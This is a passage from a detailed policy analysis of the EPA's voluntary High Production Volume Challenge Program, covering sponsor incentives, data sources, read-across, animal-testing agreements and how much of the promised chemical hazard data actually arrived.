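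The possible test results also matter, probably more. Stupi warned that bad results could lead to restrictions on a product, claims for bodily injury and liability for contaminated soil. If a company expects to lose L on average from publishing the results, it bears that loss whether it volunteers or is compelled, so the condition for volunteering becomes V + L ≤ p × (M + L). With L at $200,000, a company that already holds most of the studies needs a 63 percent probability of a rule before it joins, up from 13 percent. If its private studies are reassuring, L is negative, because publication helps sell the product. Under this model, companies would have readily sponsored chemicals they believed harmless and held back on those they had doubts about. If that happened, the unsponsored chemicals would be more hazardous as a group than the sponsored ones.

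The simple version also assumes only one company. Under the Challenge, one sponsor was enough to keep a chemical out of the test rule, and the data became public, so the chemical's other manufacturers could benefit without paying. Segerson and Miceli found that this temptation to free-ride can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry that must meet a joint emissions target or face a tax, and concluded that some companies still have an incentive to take part even when the others do not. Similarly, around half of the producers signed up for the Challenge. Consortia reduced the free-rider problem by splitting the cost, but they could not make a competitor join.

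### Whether other voluntary programmes changed behaviour

The Challenge was one of many voluntary programmes. In *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms*, Mazurek counted 42 voluntary initiatives that EPA and industry associations had developed at the federal level since 1988. Researchers have studied two of the largest, 33/50 and Responsible Care, by comparing participants with companies that stayed out. These comparisons are difficult because companies choose whether to join. A company that already planned to cut its pollution may join for the credit, and its cuts then look like an effect of the programme.

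EPA launched 33/50 in 1991. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic pollutants by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995, compared with 1988. EPA reported that by July 1991 more than 200 companies had committed to reductions totalling more than 200 million pounds. Innes and Sam (2008) put the eventual number of participants at more than 1,200. Because EPA measured from 1988, participants could count reductions they had made before the programme began.

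Early studies reached mixed conclusions about whether the 33/50 program had any effect of its own. In *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Bi and Khanna (2012) attributed part of the confusion to those studies counting a whole company as either in or out, although a company may own many plants and enrol only some of them. Using plant records from 1988 to 1995, they found that releases fell significantly faster at participating plants than at the others. The difference shrank when they used company-level data.

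Innes and Sam also found that pollution fell. EPA had promised that participation would be "enforcement neutral", meaning that it would neither relax its scrutiny of companies that joined nor increase its scrutiny of those that did not, but Innes and Sam found that participants got lighter scrutiny. If companies foresaw this, they may have joined for a reason that resembles the motive in Segerson and Miceli's model, spending money to reduce their exposure to a regulator.

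The results for Responsible Care were worse. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but they prescribed activities and set no targets. For instance, a member had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but could decide how much to reduce and how. One CMA board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies graded their own progress each year, nobody outside had to check the grades, and the CMA had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

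King and Lenox used Responsible Care to test whether peer pressure, shared norms and the exchange of good practice can discipline an industry without formal penalties, or whether poor performers will join for the good name and then do little. Comparing chemical companies inside and outside the programme, they found no sign that membership had sped up environmental improvement, and they concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, but mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Terry Yosie, a trade association official, replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that members now faced a mandatory security programme with outside verification.

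King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article from the Tuck School of Business, that successful self-regulation programmes have pressure from advocacy groups or a threat of regulation, along with impartial checks on compliance, often by third parties. The Challenge had both kinds of pressure at the start. Compliance was also easier to check than under Responsible Care, because each sponsor had promised a file on a named chemical by a stated year. EPA would post the files online, so anyone could see which ones were missing, though judging their quality would take a toxicologist.

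## What a sponsor submitted and where the data came from

Most sponsors relied mainly on old studies, results from similar chemicals and computer estimates instead of new tests. The rules for accepting these alternatives therefore largely determined what the Challenge produced.

### From commitment letter to final data set

A company joined by sending EPA a short letter that listed the chemicals it would sponsor, the year it would submit a plan for each, and a technical contact. It then searched the scientific literature and its own files for studies that covered the SIDS endpoints.

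For each study it wanted to use, the company wrote a "robust summary" of the objectives, methods, results and conclusions. The summary had to be detailed enough for an expert to judge the study without the full report. EPA did not accept the brief statements in material safety data sheets, the hazard sheets suppliers give customers.

The sponsor sent these summaries to EPA with a test plan, which did not have to propose any tests. For each endpoint, the sponsor could cite an existing study, offer an estimate, argue that a test would serve no purpose, or propose a new test.

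*Animal Use and Lessons Learned in the U.S. High Production Volume Chemicals* (Bishop, Manuppello and colleagues, 2012) describes the exchange between EPA and the sponsor of benzene phosphinic acid, a corrosive industrial chemical. The sponsor proposed no further tests on mammals, arguing that earlier studies had already established corrosion as the basis of the chemical's toxicity. In those studies, researchers had put the chemical directly into animals' stomachs, where it caused bleeding and tissue death and sometimes perforated the gut.

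EPA posted such plans online after a quick check for completeness, with a note that it had not yet reviewed them. Sponsors then had to wait 120 days before starting any tests, while EPA and anyone else could comment. Few outsiders did. EPA reported in 2004 that EDF had commented on 89 percent of the posted plans, two animal welfare groups on 62 percent, and private individuals and all other groups on fewer than 3 percent.

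EPA did not accept the sponsor's argument about benzene phosphinic acid. The agency cited a 1981 study in which animals ate the substance in their food for 14 days at lower doses without apparent distress. It recommended a combined test for repeated-dose, reproductive and developmental toxicity.

The sponsor did only part of this. In 2003 it ran a 28-day repeated-dose study in rodents. For the other two endpoints, it used a 1996 test of a similar substance, toldimfos. The highest dose without harmful effects was 779 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in males and 859 in females, compared with 863 in the 1981 study.

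Bishop and her co-authors, who all worked for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), use this case to argue that EPA gave too little weight to animal welfare. The new study largely repeated the old result, but nobody could have known it would, because a 14-day study can miss damage that takes longer to appear. The case also shows how much freedom sponsors had. EPA asked for one test, but the sponsor ran a different one and used data on another chemical for the remaining endpoints.

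Once any tests were done, the sponsor added robust summaries of the results and submitted a final data set. Denison (2007), in *High Hopes, Low Marks*, EDF's final assessment of the Challenge, notes that EPA asked sponsors to answer its comments within 60 days. Many sponsors gave EPA no formal reply, and fewer replied to public comments than to EPA's. EPA could not compel them to reply or change their plans.

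### The international route

Companies could also meet their commitment through the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), a group of national chemical trade associations. In 1998 the ICCA promised screening data and hazard assessments for 1,000 chemicals by the end of 2004, through the existing OECD programme. By July 2004, companies had sponsored 1,371 chemicals directly under the Challenge and 851 only through the ICCA.

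The company or consortium first had to find an OECD government willing to co-sponsor the chemical. It gathered the existing data, filled any gaps, and drafted an initial assessment report with robust summaries attached. The sponsoring government reviewed the draft, and representatives of the other OECD members then discussed it at a meeting. They could approve the report or send it back for more work. The OECD published the report once they approved it.

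The OECD route produced a more useful document than the Challenge required. Direct sponsors only had to supply data, while an OECD report assessed the chemical's hazards, recommended whether to study it further, and included some information on exposure.

Outsiders had less influence under the ICCA route, which did not require a test plan or let the public comment before testing began. A toxicologist at EDF could object to a weak estimate in a direct submission while there was still time to run a test instead. The public usually saw the work on an ICCA chemical only after governments had approved it.

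### How an old study qualified

Many of the studies in company files were decades old and did not follow current laboratory standards. EPA's *Determining the Adequacy of Existing Data* (1999) told sponsors how to decide which to keep. It said that information could come from any source as long as it was adequate and public.

EPA divided the assessment into two tiers. Tier I covered whether a study was reported in enough detail to interpret. The sponsor had to identify the test substance and its known impurities and, for a toxicity study, report the species, the number of animals in each group, the doses, the route and length of exposure, the controls and the statistical analysis. If any required item was missing, the study normally failed and the endpoint counted as a data gap.

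Tier II was a check on whether a study that had passed Tier I gave the information needed for the endpoint, and EPA allowed considerable judgement in making it. A standard acute toxicity test used about five animals at each dose and observed them for 14 days. EPA said that an old test with two or three animals per dose and as little as seven days of observation might be acceptable if the survivors had recovered. If no animal died at an oral dose of 2,000 milligrams per kilogram, the sponsor did not need to find the lethal dose.

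A sponsor could also use several weak studies together to satisfy an endpoint. EPA gave the example of a chemical with several repeated-dose studies, each with a flaw such as too few animals or only one dose level. Together they could be adequate if they all showed damage to the same organ at about the same dose.

Toxicologists had a similar scoring system, which Klimisch and colleagues proposed in 1997. It rated studies as reliable without restrictions (1), reliable with restrictions (2), not reliable (3) or impossible to assign (4). EPA said that studies with a score of 3 or 4 would generally fail Tier I. EPA also set a lower bar for adequacy than Klimisch and colleagues had, because it required only that data help to identify a hazard, not that they be useful for assessing risk.

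These rules were reasonable for a screening programme, since repeating a usable study would use money and animals without adding much. Their main weakness was that the sponsor chose which studies to summarise. EPA said only that it was "prudent" to make public the studies a sponsor had reviewed but not used, possibly as a bibliography. A robust summary helps an outside expert spot a bad study, but the expert cannot evaluate a study that the sponsor left out. *Safety Of Many Commercial Chemicals Remains Largely Unknown*, a 2006 TerraDaily news report, raised the broader concern that, because the programme was voluntary, companies might withhold information on chemicals they knew to be harmful.

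### How sponsors filled gaps without tests

If a chemical had no adequate study, the sponsor could often estimate the result from tested members of the same category, a method called read-across. This works only if the members' properties follow a regular pattern.

Suppose a category contains five chemicals that differ only in the length of their carbon chains. Rats tolerate 100 milligrams per kilogram a day of the shortest, 200 of the middle one and 400 of the longest. A sponsor could reasonably estimate a tolerable dose between 100 and 200 for the second chemical and between 200 and 400 for the fourth. It would have less basis for estimating the dose for a sixth chemical with an even longer chain. These estimates fail if one of the chemicals breaks down in the body into something unusually toxic, so the sponsor had to present the numbers and justify the category.

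After receiving the sponsor's final analysis, EPA would either agree that the category had "held" or tell the sponsor that it might need to restructure the category or run more tests.

Sponsors grouped most chemicals into categories. EPA found that 81 percent of the chemicals in test plans submitted by July 2004 belonged to a category. By January 2010, according to Bishop and colleagues, sponsors had submitted 428 plans for 1,420 chemicals. Of these plans, 125 covered categories, which contained 1,117 chemicals in total, or about nine per category. The other 303 plans covered one chemical each.

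Sponsors and reviewers negotiated over testing, as they did for the petroleum gases category. A testing group run by the American Petroleum Institute sponsored this category, which included methane, ethane, propane, butane and isobutane. The group initially proposed separate acute, repeated-dose, reproductive and developmental tests on each of these gases except methane, for which it proposed none.

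Bishop and colleagues criticise this plan because the gases harm people mainly by displacing oxygen and explode at concentrations too low to affect health. A laboratory therefore cannot safely expose animals to enough gas to learn much about its toxicity. After EPA and animal welfare groups commented, the sponsor dropped the acute tests and the separate reproductive and developmental tests. It ran combined tests on the four gases instead and found no health effects or very minor ones.

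These four results could support estimates for mixtures made up mainly of the same gases. For methane, the sponsor argued that health tests were unnecessary because of its physical properties and its presence everywhere in the environment, including the human gut. EPA disagreed, but the sponsor had the final say and refused to change its plan. Methane has the shortest carbon chain in the series, so any estimate from the other gases would be an extrapolation, though a fairly safe one, since none of the four did much harm.

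EPA's requests did not always lead to new tests in other categories either. For ionone derivatives, a group of flavour and fragrance ingredients, the agency recommended a developmental study that would have used more than 1,000 animals. The sponsor instead submitted a fuller analysis of a 1986 hamster study it had already cited. But in the fuel oils category, the ACC went ahead with fish tests on two representative oils. Both results fell within the range the ACC's test plan had reported for similar products.

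Sponsors could also estimate a result directly from a chemical's structure. EPA's ECOSAR program, for example, predicts toxicity to fish, invertebrates and algae. For many classes of chemicals, it uses a straight line fitted to past test results:

log LC50 = a − b × log Kow

LC50 is the concentration that kills half the fish, and Kow is the octanol–water partition coefficient, which measures how readily a chemical moves from water into a fatty solvent. The constants a and b come from tests on chemicals in the same class. Chemicals with a higher Kow enter a fish's tissues more readily and kill at lower concentrations. The line becomes unreliable for chemicals that barely dissolve in water or that poison fish differently from the tested chemicals.

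EPA used ECOSAR to assess new chemicals that had no test data, but it generally wanted Challenge sponsors to submit a fish study of a similar chemical as well. Bishop and colleagues found only 29 cases in which sponsors relied on ECOSAR without such a study, and EPA rejected 11 of them. They consider EPA's stricter treatment of sponsors inconsistent, but it is easier to defend than they allow, because sponsors had promised to fill data gaps and ECOSAR was a tool for working without the missing data.

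### The October 1999 letter and animal testing

Animal protection groups had no part in designing the Challenge. They feared it would kill millions of animals, and their protests led to an agreement with the White House and EPA. EPA set out the terms in a letter to participants on October 14, 1999.

EPA's letter told companies not to test on animals if a validated alternative was reasonably and practically available. They were to use existing data as fully as possible and think about what each test would add, rather than work through a "rote checklist". The letter also asked them to use categories and estimates based on chemical structure. Companies were not to run repeated-dose or reproductive tests on closed-system intermediates, which factories make and consume with little chance of exposure.

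In the letter, EPA also deferred animal tests on individual chemicals until November 2001 and any testing of closed-system intermediates until 2003, because it expected that validated non-animal methods for some endpoints might soon be available. Testing within categories could go ahead. Another of the letter's principles was a 120-day wait before testing, which EDF went on to use even more than the animal protection groups did.

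Bishop and colleagues estimated how many animals the programme would have used if sponsors had tested all 1,420 chemicals from scratch. Their figures for individual tests reproduce their two totals:

| Test | Animals per chemical, separate tests | Animals per chemical, combined test |
|---|---|---|
| Acute toxicity, fish | 60 | 60 |
| Acute toxicity, mammals | 10 | 10 |
| Repeated-dose toxicity | 40 | Included below |
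| Developmental toxicity | 1,160 | Included below |
| Reproductive toxicity | 1,160 | Included below |
| Combined test for these three endpoints | None | 580 |
| Chromosome damage | 50 | 50 |
| Total per chemical | 2,480 | 700 |
| Total for 1,420 chemicals | About 3.5 million | 994,000 |

They put actual use at about 127,000 animals, less than 4 percent of the higher total. The lower total is a fairer comparison because EPA recommended the combined test. On that basis, sponsors used about 13 percent of the animals that full testing would have required.

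The figure of 127,000 is an estimate. Bishop and colleagues counted the tests in the latest document on file for each chemical. If a sponsor had not responded to EPA's comments, they assumed it ran the tests EPA had recommended, though some of those tests may never have been run.

The letter probably accounts for only a small share of the animals spared. Read-across and existing studies spared the most, and sponsors could already use both before October 1999 and had a financial reason to do so. The letter's influence is clearer for chromosome damage. In February 1999, EPA had described its policy as requiring live-animal tests for this endpoint when no data existed, but the letter encouraged tests on cells in a dish. Bishop and colleagues counted 96 of these cell tests, which spared about 4,800 animals. Sponsors also proposed 29 live-animal tests for the same endpoint, and only six gave the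 justification EPA had asked for.

Sponsors proposed 334 animal tests in their test plans. In its reviews, EPA judged 49 of them unnecessary and recommended replacing another 62 with tests that used fewer animals or none. Together, these changes would have spared about 36,000 animals. But EPA also asked for 154 additional tests, which would have used about 57,000.

Sponsors followed only some of EPA's advice. They ran 12 of the 49 tests that EPA considered unnecessary and refused 79 of the 154 that it wanted added. The refusals spared about 28,500 animals but left EPA without 46 combined tests it thought necessary to screen for reproductive or developmental harm. The total number of animals fell only slightly, from about 129,500 in the original plans to 126,500.

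### Where the data came from

By July 2004, sponsors had submitted robust summaries of 11,601 existing studies. EPA classified 4,800 of the studies as published and 6,801 (59 percent) as unpublished. It concluded that many sponsors had put significant effort into evaluating their chemicals before the Challenge but had often not released the results.

EPA treated all the unpublished studies as previously unavailable to the public. That probably overstates the number somewhat, because Toxline already held summaries of some company studies.

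A count of studies does not show how many data gaps the studies filled, because a well-known chemical may have several studies of the same effect and an obscure one may have none. Denison therefore used EPA's figures for the share of required data that came from each source. Bishop and colleagues made a similar count, but only for endpoints that would normally need tests on fish or mammals.

| Source of the data | All SIDS endpoints, from EPA's figures | Endpoints normally needing animal tests, from Bishop and colleagues |
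|---|---|---|
| Existing studies | 50–60%, including 30–35% from unpublished studies | 27% |
| Read-across and other estimates | 30–40% | 55% from read-across |
| Cell tests and other non-animal methods | Not listed separately | 1.2% |
| Reasons for not testing, including closed-system use | Not listed separately | About 10% |
| New tests | Under 10% | 6.6%, all on animals |

EPA's figures include simple properties such as melting point, which a sponsor could look up in a handbook. This probably explains much of the difference between the columns. Existing studies filled most of the gaps overall, but only about a quarter of the gaps that would normally require animal tests. Nearly all the health endpoints were in this second group.

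The unpublished studies gave the industry an argument against the surveys that had led to the Challenge. Denison summarises the ACC's position, in his own words, as "There never really was any 'toxic ignorance.'" On this view, companies already had all the data they needed to prove their chemicals safe, and the surveys had missed them. Denison cites six texts by ACC staff that he says make versions of this and a related claim.

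One of the six is *Open secrets* (Conrad, 2006), by a lawyer for the ACC. Its subtitle refers to "the widespread availability of information about the health and environmental effects of chemicals", and its abstract begins with the claim that numerous mechanisms ensure the disclosure of chemical hazards to the public. This is more modest than the claim in Denison's summary, because information can be widely available while many chemicals still lack basic tests. In its comments on EPA's test rule, the ACC criticised the surveys for searching only electronic databases, but it did not say that companies had everything they needed.

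Denison replied that unpublished studies had filled only about a third of the data gaps, and that EDF and EPA had often questioned their quality. Sponsors had produced most or all of the estimates for the Challenge itself, so companies could not have had them before 1998. He also accused the ACC of inconsistency over costs. EPA put the cost of a full set of new tests at $250,000 per chemical, so the ACC's estimate of $500 million would have covered 2,000 chemicals, more than the roughly 1,900 that companies had sponsored from the original list.

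The point about costs is weaker than the others, because companies made their estimate before searching their files and may have budgeted for the worst case. But if they did not know how much data they had, they could hardly have known that their chemicals were safe.

Bishop and colleagues come closer to the industry's view. They say that the large supply of existing studies and data on similar chemicals "contrasts sharply" with the findings of EDF and EPA, and that both surveys overlooked many databases. By their own count, however, existing studies filled only 27 percent of the endpoints that would normally need animal tests, even after sponsors had searched their private files. EPA's 1998 search of public databases had found data on roughly two of six endpoints for the average chemical, or about a third. The two counts cover somewhat different endpoints and chemicals, and sponsors had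 to meet a quality standard that the 1998 search did not apply. Still, if companies had held nearly complete data in 1998, existing studies should have filled far more than 27 percent of the endpoints.

The industry's best argument is for read-across: an experienced company toxicologist may have had good reason to expect an untested chemical to behave like its tested relatives, and the surveys did not count this knowledge. But that judgement depends on whether the chemicals were grouped correctly, and outside reviewers disputed many of the categories once sponsors had written them down.

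The public record was incomplete partly because companies had not published many of their studies and partly because many chemicals had never undergone the tests. Companies had no general duty to submit studies that found little or no harm, so "withheld" is usually too strong a word for the unpublished ones.

Section 8(e) of TSCA required companies to tell EPA about any study that suggested a substantial risk. If a sponsor found an old, unreported study in its files that showed birth defects in rats, submitting it would have filled a data gap under the Challenge, but it could also have exposed the company to penalties for failing to report it earlier. The company would then have had a reason to leave out the kind of study that the public most needed to see.

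EPA addressed this problem in the October 1999 letter. In its public notice of December 2000, EPA explained that people had raised concerns about how the Challenge related to section 8(e). To encourage "the fullest use of existing test data", EPA said it would treat old studies as described in the letter. The notice does not repeat the terms or give the number of companies that had studies they should have reported.

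## How much of the promised data arrived

By July 2007, at least 18 months after the last deadline, sponsors had delivered what they considered final data for 959 of the 1,899 listed chemicals they had promised to cover, or 51 percent. Denison's count for EDF is the best evidence of how much of the data arrived, because EPA's progress figures mostly covered promises and test plans.

### The deadlines

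The deadlines in the 1998 framework differ from those in later documents. EPA's *Status Report on the High Production Volume (HPV) Challenge Program* (2001) gives 2003 as the deadline for the last test plans, but a timeline in EPA's 2004 report gives the end of 2004. An appendix to the 2004 report differs from that timeline.

| Document | Last test plans | End of sponsors' work | All data public |
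|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, October 1998 | Work to start by 2003 | Tests finished by end of 2004 | Mid-2005 |
| EPA, 2001 | 2003 | Tests finished by end of 2004 | "By 2005" |
| EPA, 2004, timeline | End of 2004 | Data submitted by end of 2005 | No date |
| EPA, 2004, appendix | No date | Tests finished by end of 2004 | End of 2005 |
| Denison, 2007 | 2003 | Final data submitted by end of 2004 | End of 2005 |

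EPA's two 2004 versions of the deadline are compatible only if a sponsor could finish its tests in December 2004, take a year to write them up, and have EPA publish the results immediately. Denison treated the end of 2004 as the deadline for final data, although one of his endnotes gives the end of 2005. In July 2007, the missing data were two and a half years late by the 2004 date and a year and a half late by the 2005 date.

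EPA had also delayed some of the work. In November 1999, *EPA HPV Chemicals Program Start Date Extended To November 2001* (1999), in the trade newsletter The Tan Sheet, reported that EPA had postponed the start of the testing programme by two years. This was probably the deferral of animal tests on individual chemicals that EPA had set out in its October letter to participants. EPA did not move the end date, but sponsors of those chemicals still had about three years for tests that take weeks or months, so the deferral can explain little of the data still missing in 2007.

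### Commitments and test plans up to 2004

Companies made most of their promises early. In the first sign-up round in 1999, they promised data on more than 1,100 chemicals, according to the Environmental Defense Fund. EPA counted 2,155 chemicals by December 2000 and gave the same number ten months later. By July 2004 the total had risen only to 2,222.

Test plans took longer. EPA had received 55 plans covering 383 chemicals by October 2001. Denison and Florini counted 194 plans covering 951 chemicals at the end of 2002, and found that plans for nearly 400 other chemicals were late. They also reported that more than 90 percent of the plans received had arrived in or before the year the sponsor had promised, but that figure leaves out the plans that had not arrived at all. Of the roughly 1,350 chemicals that had a plan or should have had one by then, about 30 percent had none.

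Some companies were much more punctual than others. BASF was not more than a year late with any of its 35 direct commitments. Vulcan Chemicals was more than a year late with 9 of its 14, and Aztec Peroxides with all 10.

By July 2004, EPA reported that 353 plans covered 92 percent of the chemicals that companies had sponsored directly (1,266 of 1,371). EPA had written to sponsors with overdue plans that April, and 24 of those sponsors still owed plans for 47 chemicals.

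The 92 percent figure excludes the 851 chemicals that companies had sponsored only through the ICCA, the international route, which did not require test plans. EPA tracked progress on that route by counting the chemicals that OECD governments had discussed at an assessment meeting. By July 2004, governments had discussed 229 (24 percent) of the 974 ICCA chemicals, which include 123 that companies had sponsored by both routes.

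EPA did not combine the two results, but its figures imply that between 1,372 and 1,495 of the 2,222 sponsored chemicals (62 to 67 percent) had either a US test plan or an OECD review. The total is 1,495 if none of the 229 chemicals with an OECD review also had a US test plan, and 1,372 if all 123 chemicals with double sponsorship had both.

Sponsors could also move their commitments to the international route, and Denison and Florini reported in March 2003 that more than 230 had done so in the previous year alone. If a chemical moved before its sponsor had filed a test plan, EPA no longer counted that plan as missing in its figures for the direct route, so these moves probably raised the 92 percent figure.

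A test plan was only the halfway point to a final data set. When EPA published its 2004 report, sponsors had only weeks left to finish their tests. In the report's conclusions, EPA said it was "very pleased" with the response from companies but gave no figure for final data sets.

### The count of July 2007

Denison started from the 2,782 chemicals on the original list. EPA had removed 425 of them. Companies no longer made 327 of these in high volumes, 53 were polymers or inorganic chemicals that EPA had listed by mistake, and 45 were mostly natural products, such as sugars and fatty acids, for which screening tests would have added nothing. OECD governments were handling another 193. That left 2,164 chemicals for industry, of which companies had sponsored 1,899, or 88 percent. The other 265, known as orphans, had no sponsor.

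The sponsorship rate was this high partly because the list had shrunk. Denison (2004), in *Orphan Chemicals in the HPV Challenge*, counted 1,916 sponsored and 532 unsponsored chemicals in January 2004, a rate of 78 percent. By 2007 the rate was ten points higher, but the number of sponsored chemicals had fallen by 17. The rate rose because EPA had removed many unsponsored chemicals whose production had dropped below a million pounds. Denison had foreseen this and estimated that the true rate, without such chemicals, was already 88 to 92 percent.

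For the sponsored chemicals, he counted initial and final submissions. On the direct route, these were the test plan and the final data set. On the international route, they were usually the draft assessment report and the version that OECD governments approved.

| | Direct route | International route | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored chemicals | 1,165 | 734 | 1,899 |
| With an initial submission | 1,134 (97%) | 381 (52%) | 1,515 (80%) |
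| With a final submission | 629 (54%) | 330 (45%) | 959 (51%) |

The final percentages are close, but work on the two routes stalled at different points. Almost every direct sponsor had submitted a test plan, but 505 chemicals with plans still lacked final data. On the international route, most of the unfinished chemicals had no initial submission. Governments had approved 246 of the 256 draft reports. Sponsors wrote a draft only after filling the data gaps, so it came much later than a test plan did.

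Denison acknowledges that sponsors on the international route had less control over their timing. But EPA had accepted this route only on condition that companies finish by the end of 2004.

Direct sponsors had less of an excuse. EPA was late with some of its comments, and as of July 2007 it had not commented on any of the 31 most recent plans whose 120-day comment period had closed. The average plan covered about three chemicals, so these delays probably affected about 100 of the 505 unfinished chemicals. Sponsors could have tested those without EPA's comments, because EPA had asked them to wait only until the comment period ended.

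The figure of 959 favors sponsors because Denison counted a data set as final if the sponsor said it was or had indicated in an earlier document that it considered the data complete. In some of these cases, EPA had not yet received or posted a final submission. EPA had only begun to check the final data sets, and it soon found gaps in some.

### One count, several percentages

Denison's 959 chemicals are 51 percent of those companies sponsored, but a smaller share of those the Challenge was meant to cover. His chart gives another figure, 40 percent of the original list. Environmental Defense (2007) reported in a press release that 47 percent of the final data sets had arrived.

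The two higher figures appear to include chemicals that OECD governments had handled without industry sponsors. In his detailed count, Denison found 353 industry-sponsored chemicals on the OECD route with no initial submission, but his conclusion lists 387 chemicals on that route. The extra 34 were probably among the 193 chemicals that governments had taken on. If governments had finished the other 159, then 1,118 chemicals (959 + 159) had final data. That is 40 percent of the original 2,782 chemicals and 47 percent of the 2,357 that remained after EPA's removals, which matches both published figures.

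| Chemicals in the denominator | Number | With final data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored by industry | 1,899 | 959 | 51% |
| Left for industry to sponsor | 2,164 | 959 | 44% |
| Original list | 2,782 | 959 | 34% |
| Original list, counting governments' work | 2,782 | 1,118 | 40% |
| Original list without removals, counting governments' work | 2,357 | 1,118 | 47% |

The best percentage depends on the question. The 51 percent figure is the one to use for judging whether sponsors kept their word, because it leaves out chemicals that no company had promised to cover. The 44 percent figure also counts these orphans against the industry, so it is a better measure of how far companies as a whole met EPA's request. The fairest measure of whether data exist, regardless of who produced them, is 47 percent. The 34 percent figure is too harsh because it counts sugars and discontinued products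 as failures and excludes governments' work.

Denison made a similar error when he described the 265 orphans as 10 percent of the chemicals "eligible for sponsorship". They were 10 percent of the original list, but 12 percent of the 2,164 eligible chemicals. This error made the industry look slightly better.

The ACC gave a far more favourable account. According to Denison, it repeatedly claimed that the Challenge was finished and had already provided complete data for more than 2,200 HPV chemicals. That is close to the 2,272 chemicals that companies had promised to cover. These were 1,899 chemicals on the original list and 373 others, mostly lower-volume chemicals that companies had included to fill out a category.

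Sponsors had submitted final data for 236 of the 373 extra chemicals, which brought their total to 1,195 of 2,272, or 53 percent. Governments had probably finished another 159, for a combined 1,354, about 850 short of 2,200. If Denison reports the claim fairly, the ACC was counting promised work as completed.

### The record after 2007

The last official tally is on EPA's *Basic Information* web page, archived in May 2009. EPA called the programme a success because companies had sponsored over 2,200 chemicals as of June 2007, about 1,400 directly and more than 860 internationally. The page does not give the number of final data sets, but it shows that sponsors had continued to submit old studies, raising the total from 11,601 in July 2004 to about 14,600, including more than 8,100 that companies had not published before. By August 2009, EPA was no longer updating the information on its *Voluntary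 Chemical Sponsorships* page, according to a note on the page.

In *(How) Can ChAMP get back on track?* (May 2009), Denison wrote that EPA had received final data for some 1,200 chemicals. The 2007 total was already 1,195 with the extra chemicals included, so his figure may be that number rounded rather than an improvement on 959.

Bishop and colleagues counted 428 test plans in January 2010, 75 more than EPA had received by July 2004. EPA had commented on 413 of them, and sponsors had revised 330. These figures don't give a completion rate, because a sponsor that had filled every gap at the start might have had nothing to revise, and a revised plan might still have called for tests that the sponsor never ran.

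*ChAMP* (Denison 2009), a critique of EPA's programme for assessing the chemicals, reports that EPA gave eight chemicals high priority because their sponsors had never followed through on their commitments and no hazard data existed. Apart from such cases, the public record does not show how many of the 940 sponsored chemicals without final data in July 2007 ever got them.

### Who could follow the programme

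When EPA set out the Challenge in December 2000, it promised that the public could follow each chemical's progress online. The chemical industry agreed to track its members' commitments and help the public find their test plans and study summaries.

The industry started a web-based tracking system but abandoned it. EPA posted a table of commitments with links to the companies' letters, but by July 2007 it had not updated the table for 18 months. The agency otherwise published only two status reports, in 2001 and 2004, so outsiders could not get a current total from EPA in most years.

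EPA's database of test results was also late. In 2001 the agency expected to have a full searchable system by late 2002, and in 2004 it expected a first release by early 2005. It opened the High Production Volume Information System to the public in April 2006. A year later the database held 348 submissions covering 873 chemicals.

Part of the problem was how sponsors had submitted their data. EPA had given out more than 250 CD-ROMs with a data-entry program, but by October 2001 only a few sets of summaries had come back in that format. EPA also accepted other electronic documents and paper copies, and staff later had to enter most of the data by hand. The database also did not clearly separate initial from final submissions, so users could not rely on it to tell which sponsors had finished.

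EDF filled the gap with its HPV Tracker, a publicly searchable online spreadsheet. It listed the sponsors and chemicals on both routes and their commitments, test plans, revisions and comments. EDF updated it 17 times in three years, and Denison called it the only source of such current information. EDF also used its records to name companies that were late, which kept up some of the public pressure that had helped start the programme. In his 2007 report, Denison listed the companies and consortia responsible for the 31 directly sponsored chemicals that still had no initial submission.

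This made EDF the main group tracking the results of a programme it had helped to design. It had reasons to want the Challenge to succeed, but it was also campaigning for a stronger chemicals law, and a weak result would help its case. It commented on and graded most of the test plans, so it was not a neutral observer.

The counts are more reliable than the grades. EDF's total of 2,272 sponsored chemicals is close to EPA's figure for June 2007, and its figures for each route add up. No official count of final data sets exists to compare with the 959, but Denison took sponsors at their word, which should have made the industry's record look better. His F for final submissions, by contrast, depended on a school grading scale in which anything below 60 percent fails.

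GAO, which had no part in designing the Challenge, told a Senate committee in 2006 that the programme's purpose was laudable but that several problems remained.

### Newer high-volume chemicals

The Challenge covered a fixed list based on production in 1990, but companies kept producing more of other chemicals. In 2004, Denison identified 735 that had passed the million-pound threshold by 2002. Companies had already sponsored 112 of these, mostly because they fit into a category with chemicals on the original list. EPA had expected companies to begin routinely testing new HPV chemicals.

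EPA later searched for public data on some of these chemicals, using the same six groups of endpoints as in its 1998 study:

| Chemicals | Number searched | No public data on any endpoint group | Some data on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-volume in 1990 | 2,863 | 43% | 7% |
| High-volume in 1998 and 2002, but not 1990 | 235 | 49% | 2% |
| High-volume in 2002 only | 286 | 58% | Not reported |

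Denison, who reports the newer results, notes that the search made the data look more complete than they were, because a single study of algae counted as ecotoxicity data even if nobody had tested fish. One would expect fewer studies of chemicals that companies had only recently begun to make in large amounts, but some of these had been above the threshold since at least 1998. The Challenge does not seem to have led companies to test and publish routinely.

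The ACC and other trade associations responded in 2005 with the Extended HPV Program. They asked companies to sponsor the newer chemicals by December 2005 and to submit data between 2006 and 2010. The ACC, EPA and EDF together identified 574 chemicals that no other program covered.

Unlike the Challenge, the new programme also asked for information on how people used the chemicals and might come into contact with them. Environmental Defense welcomed this, along with the industry's promise to track and report on every commitment. But it feared that sponsors might leave out some of the screening data by claiming that exposure was low, and it objected that the associations had not guaranteed EPA or the public a chance to comment before the work began.

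By July 2007, companies had sponsored 231 of the 574 chemicals, or 40 percent. The ACC's web page still gave a total from May 2006, despite the promise of public tracking, and no data from the programme had become public.

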